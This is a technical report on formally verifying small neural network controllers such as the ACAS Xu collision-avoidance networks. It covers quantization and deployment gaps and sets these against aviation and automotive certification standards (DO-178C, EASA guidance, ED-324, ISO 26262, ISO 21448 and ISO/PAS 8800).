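# Verifying Small Neural Network Controllers on Embedded Hardware

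## Small learned controllers and the processors they run on

A neural network controller is a program that turns sensor readings into commands or advice, using a formula whose constants are set by training on examples. Engineers have built such controllers for small drones and for collision avoidance between aircraft, and have proposed them for cars. The program runs on embedded hardware, which is a processor and memory inside the vehicle that do a fixed job for years on little power. Verifying the controller means proving that its outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated range. Most proofs concern an idealised network that computes without rounding, but the processor runs a smaller, less exact version. Much of the work in this field aims to reduce the difference between the two.

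### What the network computes

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies every value from the layer before by a constant (a weight), adds up the products, adds one more constant (the bias) and applies an activation function to the sum. In the networks that researchers most often verify, this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write layer i as

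V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i)

where V_{i−1} is the list of values from the previous layer, W_i the grid of weights and B_i the list of biases. The last layer usually omits the ReLU so that outputs can be negative. Training fixes the weights and biases, and from then on the network is an ordinary function that performs the same multiplications and additions on every run.

In a vehicle, a small neural network may serve as a controller, a state estimator or an advisory system. A controller sends its outputs straight to motors or control surfaces. *Deep Learning Quadcopter Control via Risk-Aware Active Learning* (2017) describes one on a nano-quadcopter's microcontroller that imitates a trajectory optimizer and runs at least 50 times faster than it. A state estimator calculates a quantity that no sensor measures directly, such as the charge left in a car battery, from its voltage, current and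 temperature. An advisory system scores a fixed set of actions, and a pilot or autopilot carries out the best one.

A network's parameters are its weights and biases, and their number determines how much memory the network needs and most of its running time. A controller with 12 inputs, two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 64 neurons each and 4 outputs has about 5,250 parameters. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the standard example in this field, each have 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and 5 outputs. That gives each network 13,000 weights and 305 biases, which take up 53 KB if stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Larger controllers have up to a few hundred thousand parameters.

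### Processors, and why approved ones lag

At the small end are microcontrollers, chips that combine a processor, program memory and working memory. STMicroelectronics' *STM32F405/415* describes one that runs at 168 MHz, with up to 1 MB of flash memory for the program and its constants and 192 KB of working memory. It can draw as little as 238 microamperes per megahertz, or about 40 milliamperes at full speed. That is roughly 0.07 to 0.14 watts over the supply range of 1.8 to 3.6 volts given in the datasheet, STMicroelectronics' *STM32F405xx STM32F407xx* (2026).

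Avionics computers use larger processors. NXP's *QorIQ® T2080 and T2081 Multicore Communications Processors* lists four cores for the T2080, running at up to 1.8 GHz and sharing 2 MB of cache, the fast memory next to the cores. A chip of this class draws watts rather than tenths of a watt. NXP designed the T2080 for network equipment, and Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, selected it for use in aircraft.

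Radack, Tiedeman and Parkinson (2018) describe that selection in *Civil Certification of Multi-core Processing Systems in Commercial Avionics*, and their account explains much of why approved hardware lags behind consumer hardware. The company considered a chip's history in civil certification, how many years it would stay on sale, and whether an operating system was available for it with evidence under DO-178C, the civil aviation software standard. It also considered speed, but chip makers optimize for average speed, while an aircraft function needs a reliable upper limit on its running time. When several cores share a cache or a memory controller, a program on one core can delay a program on another, and a full analysis of such delays depends on design data that the chip maker may not release. Wind River, which supplied the operating system, began its multi-core edition in 2014, and the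 certification effort was still under way in 2018. A processor is several years old by the end of this process, and its owners have good reason to keep it because replacing it puts a large body of approved software and evidence at risk.

Designers therefore fit the function to the processor. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) wanted a collision-avoidance function that would run on avionics already in service. They found no formal memory limit but judged that anything under 120 MB would do. Some boards now have much more memory, such as Curtiss-Wright's *V3-1223*, which has 64 GB and is offered for systems that aim at Design Assurance Level A, the strictest grade in civil aviation. A new large aircraft with such a board would have little need to save memory, but a small drone lacks the power and payload capacity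 for one, and few operators would replace working avionics to add a single function.

Even small networks can be too big for a microcontroller. The 45 networks in the ACAS Xu set have about 600,000 parameters in total. Stored at four bytes per parameter, they need 2.4 MB, more than twice the flash memory of the STM32F405. At one byte per parameter, they need 0.6 MB and fit. Some low-cost processors also lack floating-point circuits and can work only with integers. Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, add that integer-based systems are faster and use less power. Memory, speed and power are therefore all reasons to use shorter numbers, but doing so changes what the network computes.

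### The ACAS Xu prototype

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X, is a family of systems that warn of an impending mid-air collision and recommend a manoeuvre. ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, issues one of five advisories for horizontal conflicts: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.0. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

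The designers used dynamic programming, a method that works backward from possible outcomes, to compute a score for every advisory in every situation on a grid. The resulting table took hundreds of gigabytes. After they thinned it by a factor of 180, it still held five scores for each of 120 million situations, or 600 million numbers, and took more than 2 GB. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried two ways to shrink it. Exploiting the table's symmetries reduced it to 173 MB at best, and at that size the best advisory changed in 11.6% of situations. A single neural network with 600,000 parameters took 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the thinned table's size, and changed the best advisory in 2.07% of situations.

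The familiar set of 45 networks came later, to make the system faster. One pass through the large network took about 50 times as long as a table lookup, and the system must answer once a second, with up to 30 intruders in view and hundreds of passes to run. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen therefore trained a separate small network for each combination of nine values of the vertical-separation time and five previous advisories. Only one network runs in any given situation, and each takes the remaining five quantities as inputs and returns five scores. Their paper describes networks with six hidden layers of 45 neurons, 270 in total, but the networks that Katz and colleagues verified, now the common test case, have 300. The 2018 paper also picks the advisory with the highest score, whereas the published networks give the best advisory the lowest score.

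In 10 million simulated encounters, the final version of Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen's networks led to a near mid-air collision with probability 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table, though the networks reversed the direction of their advice slightly more often. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the published networks with the tables point by point. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the tables return "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where they call for a turn. Some of that gap may come from a change in the tables, since the 2026 versions hold nearly 90 million situations for each previous advisory and the 2016 table held 120 million in all. The gap is still large, and it occurs where the advice matters most. An overall accuracy figure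 hides it because most situations need no manoeuvre.

A decision diagram, which is a graph of yes-or-no questions, can also make the table fit. Boniol and colleagues used this method to encode each 944 MB table in 1.8 to 2.8 MB. The diagram preserves the best advisory exactly but drops the scores, so unlike the networks, it cannot yet handle several intruders at once.

### Testing, verification, soundness and completeness

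Testing runs the network on chosen inputs and checks each output. Verification takes a property, a statement of the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set", and either proves it or finds a counterexample, an input that violates it. A program that does this is called a verifier.

Even five inputs have too many possible combinations to test them all. If each is a 32-bit number, there are 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. With 16-bit sensors there would still be 2⁸⁰, about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, ran 860,672 inputs through a network slightly smaller than the ACAS Xu ones in 0.384 seconds on one processor core. At that rate, testing every 16-bit combination would take about 17 billion years. The 1.5 million encounters in the 2016 simulations, at a generous hundred situations each,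 cover about one part in 10¹⁶ of those combinations. Such simulations are good evidence of how often the system fails in typical traffic, but they cannot rule out a small region of wrong advice between the sampled points. For this reason, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, consider simulation insufficient as a guarantee.

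The count of 860,672 comes from an exception to this. Jia and Rinard placed a rounding step in front of the network, which moves every sensor reading to the nearest point on a grid of 32 distances, 41 angles, 41 headings and 4 values for each of the two speeds. The network can receive only these inputs, so running it on all of them is a proof. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) uses the same reduction and reports that the whole control loop is unsafe. Rounding makes the response to the sensors coarser, and enumeration quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. With 256 levels on each of five inputs, it would take just under six days at Jia and Rinard's speed. A sixth input would raise that to four years, and a seventh to about a thousand years.

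In all other cases, a verifier has to reason about whole sets of inputs at once. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. A tiny network illustrates the difference. It has one input x, two hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output y that adds them, so y = |x|.

The property "for x between −1 and 1, y is at most 1.5" is true, but a verifier that bounds each neuron separately cannot prove it. This verifier finds that both neurons lie between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound of 2 for y. It has no counterexample either, so it returns "unknown". It is sound but incomplete. A verifier that treats x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 as separate cases finds a maximum of 1 in each and proves the property. Splitting every neuron this way gives a complete method, but Katz and colleagues point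 out that a network with n ReLU neurons can require 2ⁿ cases in the worst case. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons.

The property "for x between −1 and 1, y is at least 0.1" is false at x = 0. A program that checks only −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, finds no violation and reports a proof is unsound. It always gives an answer, but its "proved" answers are unreliable. Testing is unsound in the same way when someone takes "no failure found" to mean "no failure exists".

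### The network in the proof and the network on the chip

Soundness is always relative to a mathematical object, which for an embedded controller can be any of three networks. The *real-valued network* is the layer formula computed in exact real arithmetic, and most verifiers analyze this one. The *quantized network* is the version whose weights and intermediate values engineers have rounded to a small set of numbers, often 8-bit integers. The *deployed network* is exactly what the target (the specific processor and board in service) computes, including the effects of the number format, the order of operations and any changes the compiler made to the code.

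Mistry and colleagues illustrate the first gap with a single neuron. Its inputs are 3.473, 6.675, 11.81 and 24.71, its weights are 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and 0.25, and its bias is −1.36. Exact arithmetic gives an output of 4.402. The quantized version stores each value as a whole number of small steps and discards the remainder. With steps of a quarter, for example, 6.125 becomes 24 quarters, or 6.0. The quantized neuron outputs 34 eighths, or 4.25, so at this input the property "the output is at least 4.3" holds for the real-valued neuron but fails for the quantized one.

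The same example also shows the other gap, apparently by accident. The bias is −21.76 in sixteenths. The paper's rounding rule rounds down, which gives −22, but the printed calculation uses −21, which drops the fraction as C does when converting to an integer. Here a later rounding step removes the difference, and both values lead to 34. If the sum of the products had been 91 instead of 90, −22 would have led to 34 and −21 to 35. A proof about the quantized network therefore holds on the chip only if the code rounds the way the proof assumes.

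In floating-point arithmetic, the result also depends on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In 64-bit arithmetic, working from left to right loses the 1 to rounding and gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A compiler or a parallel processor may choose either order. Szász and colleagues deliberately built networks that exploit such differences to behave well in exact arithmetic and badly in a particular deployment, and verifiers that are sound for the real-valued network accepted them. Because these networks were designed to fail, they don't show how often an honestly trained controller would go wrong. They do show that a claim of soundness must specify whether it covers the real-valued network or the deployed one.

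The problem also affects the annual contest for verifiers, which still used ACAS Xu as a benchmark in 2026. For that round, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, had to create a separate category for counterexamples that break a property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, because a verifier and the reference program can compute slightly different outputs for the same input. On embedded processors the differences are larger. Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026), in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, observe that engineers mostly verify networks on development computers and that the guarantees can fail once the quantized network runs on the device. In their tests on image classifiers, quantization errors were serious when they occurred, but they were rare and hard to predict,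 so testing is likely to miss them.

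## What aviation and automotive standards ask for

The gap between the network in a proof and the network on a chip is also a problem for certification. An applicant, the company seeking approval for an aircraft or part, has to show that the onboard software does its job. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe both accept standards written by industry committees, and an applicant that follows them rarely has to argue from first principles. No authority examines each software function of a car in this way. Car makers follow international standards mainly because business partners and courts treat them as the measure of good practice.

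Current aviation and automotive standards assume that engineers write down what the software must do, write code to match, and then show that it does. Training a network does not fit this sequence, and compressing the network adds a step that the older standards do not mention.

### Assurance levels and tracing

Before anyone writes code, engineers assess what would happen if a function failed or malfunctioned. The worst outcome determines the Design Assurance Level (DAL), which The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, defines as the rigour that a function or item requires in development. DO-178C lists the objectives that the applicant must meet at each level.

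| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Decision coverage |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement coverage |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | None | 0 | None |

The level sets how much work is required but does not imply a failure rate. This approach suits conventional software, where a given mistake is either present or absent, better than it suits neural networks, whose developers usually report performance as a percentage.

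Tracing is the core of the DO-178C evidence. Engineers break the system's requirements down into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, then into source code, which the compiler turns into the executable. Each item must trace to the one above it, and tests must show that the executable meets the requirements. For example, if a warning light must come on when less than 500 kg of fuel remains, one line of code compares the remaining fuel with 500, that line traces to the requirement, and tests on either side of 500 check it.

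None of the 13,000 weights in an ACAS Xu network corresponds to a single requirement, and changing one weight alters the network's advice in many situations. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour comes from the training data, whereas engineers state it in advance for conventional software.

One way round this is to treat the trained network as the low-level requirement: "the code shall compute this formula with these weights, in this number format." Programmers can then trace and test the code in the usual way. DO-178C is fairly strong here. Its source code reviews cover fixed-point overflow and resolution, floating-point arithmetic, memory use and worst-case execution time, and it requires some tests on the target hardware. These checks address much of the difference between the quantized network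 and the deployed one. They leave open whether the trained network gives good advice, and DO-178C has no objective written for that question.

### What one test can cover

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercised. Statement coverage requires every line to run, and decision coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires each condition inside a compound decision to change the outcome on its own. In ordinary software, an unexercised line indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or unneeded code.

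The hidden layers of a ReLU network need only a few lines:

```
for each hidden layer i
    for each neuron j in layer i
        s = bias[i][j]
        for each input k
            s = s + weight[i][j][k] * v[k]
        if s < 0 then s = 0
        u[j] = s
    v = u
```

A single run executes every line if at least one sum is negative. It also makes every loop both continue and stop, and the test "s < 0" is true for some neurons and false for others. Every decision contains only one condition, so MC/DC requires no further tests. One input therefore achieves the coverage that DO-178C requires at Level A. Bezzecchi and colleagues also conclude that a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

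The two-neuron network from the previous section, which computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows how little full coverage proves. A single test at x = 0.5 gives full coverage because the first neuron's sum is positive and the second's is negative. If training had left the second weight at −0.2 instead of −1, the output at x = 0.5 would still be 0.5, and the test would pass. At x = −0.5, the output would be 0.1 instead of 0.5.

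A code generator could instead write out each neuron as separate lines rather than use a shared loop. An ACAS Xu network would then contain 300 decisions, and the tests would have to exercise both outcomes of each. That would take more inputs, but decision coverage does not require testing combinations of outcomes, and there can be 2³⁰⁰ of them. Coverage is similarly weak for tables, since a few tests can cover the code that reads a table. However, engineers can check a table's entries one at a time against the method that produced them.

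DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows proof to replace some tests if the method is sound. An applicant could use it to submit a verifier's result instead of coverage measurements that reveal little about a neural network. The proof must apply to the code that runs on the aircraft, so the applicant also has to show that the property still holds after quantization and compilation.

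### Hardware and tools

DO-254 covers custom electronic hardware for aircraft, such as the logic loaded into a field-programmable gate array, a chip with configurable circuits. A network that runs as a program on a purchased microcontroller falls mainly under DO-178C, and confidence in the chip comes from its service history, its maker's records and tests of the software on it. If designers build the network's multiplications into a gate array, the network becomes hardware, and they must trace and verify the circuit. For levels A and B, they must also analyse whether the tests exercised the circuit's elements. Nearly every multiplier works on every input, so, as with software, a single test can exercise almost all of them without showing that the network behaves correctly on other inputs.

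DO-330 sets out how to qualify a software tool, which means showing that people can trust its output without checking it. The obligation arises when a tool replaces or reduces a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies what the tool produced. DO-178C then sorts tools by the damage they could do:

- A tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software could insert an error. A program that quantizes weights or generates code belongs here. It needs tool qualification level 1, the strictest, for Level A software, and level 4 for Level D.
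- A tool that only automates a check could fail to notice an error. A neural network verifier belongs here, at level 5, the lightest.
- If the applicant also uses that verifier's result to drop other checks or development steps, the requirement rises to level 4 for Level A and B software.

Training software could insert errors too, but few applicants would want to qualify a large open-source framework that changes every few months. They can avoid this by treating the trained weights as untrusted and verifying them independently. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires an applicant to qualify the training environment only when claiming credit for it (Objective LM-03), and the preferred approach is to rely on it as little as possible. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that fully and independently verifying an AI-based tool's output may remove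 the need to qualify the tool. This approach relies on the verifier, which can also contain errors.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA addresses the missing objectives with *learning assurance*, a process for finding and correcting errors in how a model learns from data. The agency developed the idea partly with the Swiss company Daedalean, and their *CoDANN II* (2021) sets out a W-shaped process. The usual V-shaped sequence runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing, and the W adds steps for managing data, training the model and verifying the learning. After training, developers implement the model, then verify and integrate the *inference model*, the version that runs in service.

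The current guidance is EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Concept Paper Issue 02, March 2024). It is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in an individual project through a document called a Certification Review Item. The levels in its title describe the human role and are separate from assurance levels. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act or decide under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. By these descriptions, a collision-avoidance network that advises a pilot is Level 1, and a network that flies a drone unsupervised is Level 3.

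Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the objectives relevant to a small controller. Applicants choose performance metrics and test the model against them on independent data (LM-02 and LM-05). They also give numerical bounds on how well the model generalises to inputs not in its training data (LM-04). Objective LM-06, which addresses compression most directly, requires applicants to document every transformation between training and the running model and demonstrate that it does not degrade the model's behaviour.

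LM-06, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, does not specify how much change counts as degradation. If rounding an ACAS Xu network to 8-bit integers changed the best advisory in one situation in a thousand, that average could hide changes in situations where a turn matters, as in the comparison with the tables. The applicant has to propose and defend a limit, and limiting the worst case is a stronger defence than limiting the average.

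The guidance also treats the inference model as something to verify separately, so good results for the trained network do not simply carry over to it. EASA divides robustness into model stability and robustness in adverse conditions. The first covers small disturbances in normal operation, such as sensor noise. For example, a slightly different distance reading should not produce a very different command. The second covers inputs at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Stability is easy to write as a property for a verifier because it limits the output over a small box of inputs.

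The approval also depends on the platform. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that changing the inference hardware or the development environment requires an impact analysis to determine which objectives the applicant must meet again.

EASA will at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and none at DAL A or B. The quadcopter controller that imitates an optimizer and the ACAS Xu networks that copy a table both learned from known answers. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error in simulation, fall outside Issue 02. The level restriction affects collision avoidance, the field's standard test case. Engineers generally develop the collision-avoidance equipment on today's airliners to DAL B, and a network that replaced it would presumably have to meet the same level.

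### Where the European rules stand

EASA is turning this guidance into rules. The EU's AI Act obliges EASA to build the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation law. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the task, sets out four pieces of work: a general framework, generic means of compliance, adaptations for the aviation domains that the Act names, and adaptations for other domains such as aerodromes. The terms of reference name Concept Paper Issue 02 as the basis, so Issue 02 is the best guide to what the rules will require of a converted model.

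EASA published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that should maintain the current level of safety. Comments closed on 10 March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them.

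A second proposal is meant to apply the general specifications to individual domains, including aircraft certification. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* gave 2026 as the proposal's date. It had not appeared by 2 December 2026, when EASA's list of public consultations showed no new document on AI. Until it does, applicants in Europe work from the concept paper and from terms they agree with the agency for each project.

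EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and Level 3 systems, and it is the last concept paper in the agency's current plan. Reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems are the more important additions for small controllers, because research on these controllers often involves trial-and-error training and unsupervised flight.

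### The joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324

Aviation authorities usually prefer to endorse an industry standard, as the FAA and EASA did with DO-178C. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, standards bodies in the United States and Europe, set up a joint committee to write one for machine learning. SAE calls the document ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

The draft introduces the *machine learning constituent*, which is one or more models and the data processing they need to run, treated as a single unit. Conventional standards still govern the software and hardware inside it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, before engineers move on to DO-178C or DO-254, they must make sure that the trained model's performance is preserved in the real software or system architecture. They can assess this only after integration, not within individual items. In this report's terms, the draft requires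 evidence about the quantized and deployed networks as well as the trained one.

The first issue of the standard covers only models trained offline with supervised learning, at DAL C and below, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*. Applicants cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment gives a higher level. The presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance against set thresholds, but it also describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or not. These positions are compatible only if the thresholds become requirements that the deployed code must meet.

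Publication of ED-324 has slipped. A first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for the supporting information, the worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning. Even if the standard appears on time, applicants will have to use it for months without its examples.

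### The FAA's position

The FAA has written no general rules for learned software. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that safety assurance for such systems cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance. The agency's 2024 roadmap nevertheless starts from existing processes and adds new methods only where those are clearly inadequate. An applicant proposes a specific function and agrees with the FAA on a means of compliance, which is recorded in an Issue Paper. Collins Aerospace did this for a small network that suggests cruise altitudes, at DAL D.

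The FAA's roadmap separates *learned* systems, which stay fixed after training, from *learning* systems, which keep adapting in service. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the roadmap's warning that learning systems "may necessitate new regulations". Initial approvals will cover only fixed models, which is no obstacle for small controllers.

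The FAA also has a substantive disagreement with the draft joint standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that ED-324 concentrates on the development process when it should evaluate the deployed artefact. In meetings with industry, the agency has listed characteristics for which applicants will need to set requirements:

- precision, or how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data;
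- behaviour, both inside the operational design domain and outside it;
- expected error when the model meets new inputs;
- a statistical level of confidence in the output;
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when an input changes slightly;
- completeness of the data over the valid input range.

Applicants would then show that the deployed system meets those requirements. A proof about the real-valued network would be only a first step, because the FAA's numerical requirements would apply to the program on the aircraft. This is realistic for a small controller, since engineers can compute sensitivity bounds for a network with a few hundred neurons and can sometimes test every case when it has five coarsely quantized inputs.

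The FAA is also funding research on harder cases. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies "Overarching Properties", an approach that replaces long lists of objectives with three claims: that the stated intent is right, that the implementation meets it, and that anything extra in the implementation does no harm. The report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts, so no general FAA rule on learned software was open for comment there.

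### Car standards

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address road vehicle safety, each covering different causes of danger. For example, a cruise-control system might use a small network that takes the distance to the car ahead and both cars' speeds, and outputs an acceleration.

ISO 26262, *Functional safety* (second edition, 2018), deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a flipped memory bit that corrupts a weight or an integer overflow in the code. Engineers assign each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. Unintended hard acceleration in dense traffic has the worst rating on all three scales and is graded D. Each step down on any scale lowers the grade by one.

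ISO 26262 recommends software verification methods more strongly as the ASIL rises. These include structural coverage up to MC/DC, so the one-test problem also applies to cars. They also include back-to-back testing, in which engineers run the model and the code on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This suits quantized networks well, but it checks only the chosen inputs. Tools need qualification only if they could introduce or miss an error and the process is unlikely to catch it. The manufacturer may use other methods if it can justify them, and it must define what counts as a correct output from a trained network.

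ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing malfunctions, such as a network braking late behind a slow motorcycle on a wet road. It also covers foreseeable misuse. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, and requires the manufacturer to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios by finding the conditions that trigger bad behaviour and improving or restricting the function. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criterion, picks the scenarios and decides how much driving or simulation is enough.

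ISO/PAS 8800, *Safety and artificial intelligence*, followed in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses to release guidance before a full standard is ready. It extends the other two to learned components, with a life cycle for data sets, safety requirements for the AI element, verification, monitoring in service and a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Here the manufacturer would have to show that its training data contained enough slow vehicles on wet roads. The document sets no pass marks, so the manufacturer chooses the metrics and thresholds.

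Rounding error can fall under either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, depending on how the manufacturer writes its specification. If the specification requires the acceleration computed by the code to stay within 0.1 m/s² of the real-valued network's, a larger difference is a software fault under ISO 26262. If it requires only that the car keep a safe distance, the same difference is a performance limitation under ISO 21448, and engineers will look for it in scenarios, where it is easy to miss. A numerical limit is therefore worth including in the specification, because engineers can then try to prove that the code stays within it.

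### Do existing standards suffice for low-criticality functions?

Some practitioners think existing assurance standards can cover neural networks. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford says "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance" and proposes judging each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever the technology inside. The trade group AIA wants regulators to build on existing frameworks, add rules only for genuine gaps and begin with lower-risk uses. DO-178C supports this view at Level D, which requires neither structural coverage nor tests against low-level requirements, the two areas where networks fit the standard worst. The remaining verification is largely testing against high-level requirements, and a network can pass or fail those tests like any other program.

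The opposing view goes back to the joint committee's statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, that document and an earlier industry study concluded that traditional methods alone cannot give enough confidence. The objection also applies at Level D, because tests against requirements can miss a small region of wrong outputs, just as simulations can. An engineer can read conventional code to see where its behaviour changes and put tests there, but cannot do this by reading a network's weights.

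The cruise-altitude project partly supports both views. Collins and the FAA worked within the existing framework, but Collins also supplied descriptions of its training data, training process and operational design domain, which DO-178C does not ask for. Existing standards were therefore enough for a Level D function once the parties had agreed on extra evidence. That evidence is worth writing into a common standard, because each new applicant would otherwise have to negotiate it again.

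The case for relying on DO-178C alone is much weaker at Level C than at Level D, because Level C adds objectives for low-level requirements and statement coverage. Nearly everyone agrees that there is a gap at Levels A and B, but EASA's initial policy and the first issue of ED-324 both leave those levels out.

The table below sets the evidence for a small controller against the documents that call for it and the methods that can produce it.

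| Evidence | Where the demand comes from | Methods that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Grade of the function | Functional hazard assessment in aviation; ISO 26262 | Analysis of failure effects |
| Data that cover the operational design domain | EASA Issue 02; FAA characteristics; ED-324 draft; ISO/PAS 8800 | Audits of data sets; checks for gaps in the input ranges |
| Performance on new inputs | EASA Issue 02; FAA characteristics; ISO/PAS 8800 | Independent test sets; statistical bounds; testing every case where inputs are few and coarse |
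| Limits on the output for all inputs in a range | EASA Issue 02 (stability and robustness); FAA characteristics (sensitivity) | Formal verification, which DO-333 accepts if the method is sound |
| No harmful change from compression | EASA Issue 02 (LM-06); ED-324 draft | Quantization error bounds; proofs about the quantized network; back-to-back tests |
| Code that matches its specification | DO-178C; ISO 26262 | Tracing, reviews and tests on the target; structural coverage, which adds little for a network |
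| Enough time and memory | DO-178C; ISO 26262 | Worst-case execution time and stack analysis |
| Correct custom circuits | DO-254; ISO 26262 | Simulation and tests of the circuit; formal checks |
| Trustworthy tools | DO-330; ISO 26262; ISO/PAS 8800 | Qualification, or an independent check of each output |
| Acceptable behaviour in unforeseen situations | ISO 21448; EASA Issue 02 (adverse conditions) | Closed-loop simulation and analysis; road or flight trials; a fallback controller; monitoring in service |

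## Stating safety properties and proving them before compression

Before a verifier can check a requirement such as "the system shall not advise the aircraft to carry on when another one is heading straight for it", someone has to turn it into a property, with limits on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. Engineers usually write and prove properties for the real-valued network before they compress it, while retraining is still easy. A violation at this stage must also come from the training or the requirement, because no values have been rounded yet.

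### From a requirement to inequalities

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks in terms of the five inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder, in feet; the angle θ to the intruder and its relative heading ψ, both in radians from −π to π; and the speeds v_own and v_int, in feet per second. The outputs are s_COC, the score for "clear of conflict", and s_WL, s_WR, s_SL and s_SR, the scores for weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

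Property 1 covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than the network's own aircraft. The score for "clear of conflict" must then stay below a fixed threshold:

ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145, v_int ≤ 60 ⟹ s_COC ≤ 1,500

The two angles may take any value. The inequality is slightly weaker than the requirement behind it, because "clear of conflict" could score under 1,500 and still not be chosen if a turn scored lower.

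Property 3 covers an intruder directly ahead that is flying towards the aircraft. "Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score:

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⟹ s_COC > min(s_WL, s_WR, s_SL, s_SR)

Here "directly ahead" means within 3.4 degrees of the nose. A verifier looks for a violation by searching the same box of inputs for a point where s_COC is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. Katz and colleagues applied the property to 42 of the 45 networks. They left out the three for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation, presumably because continuing on course is reasonable there.

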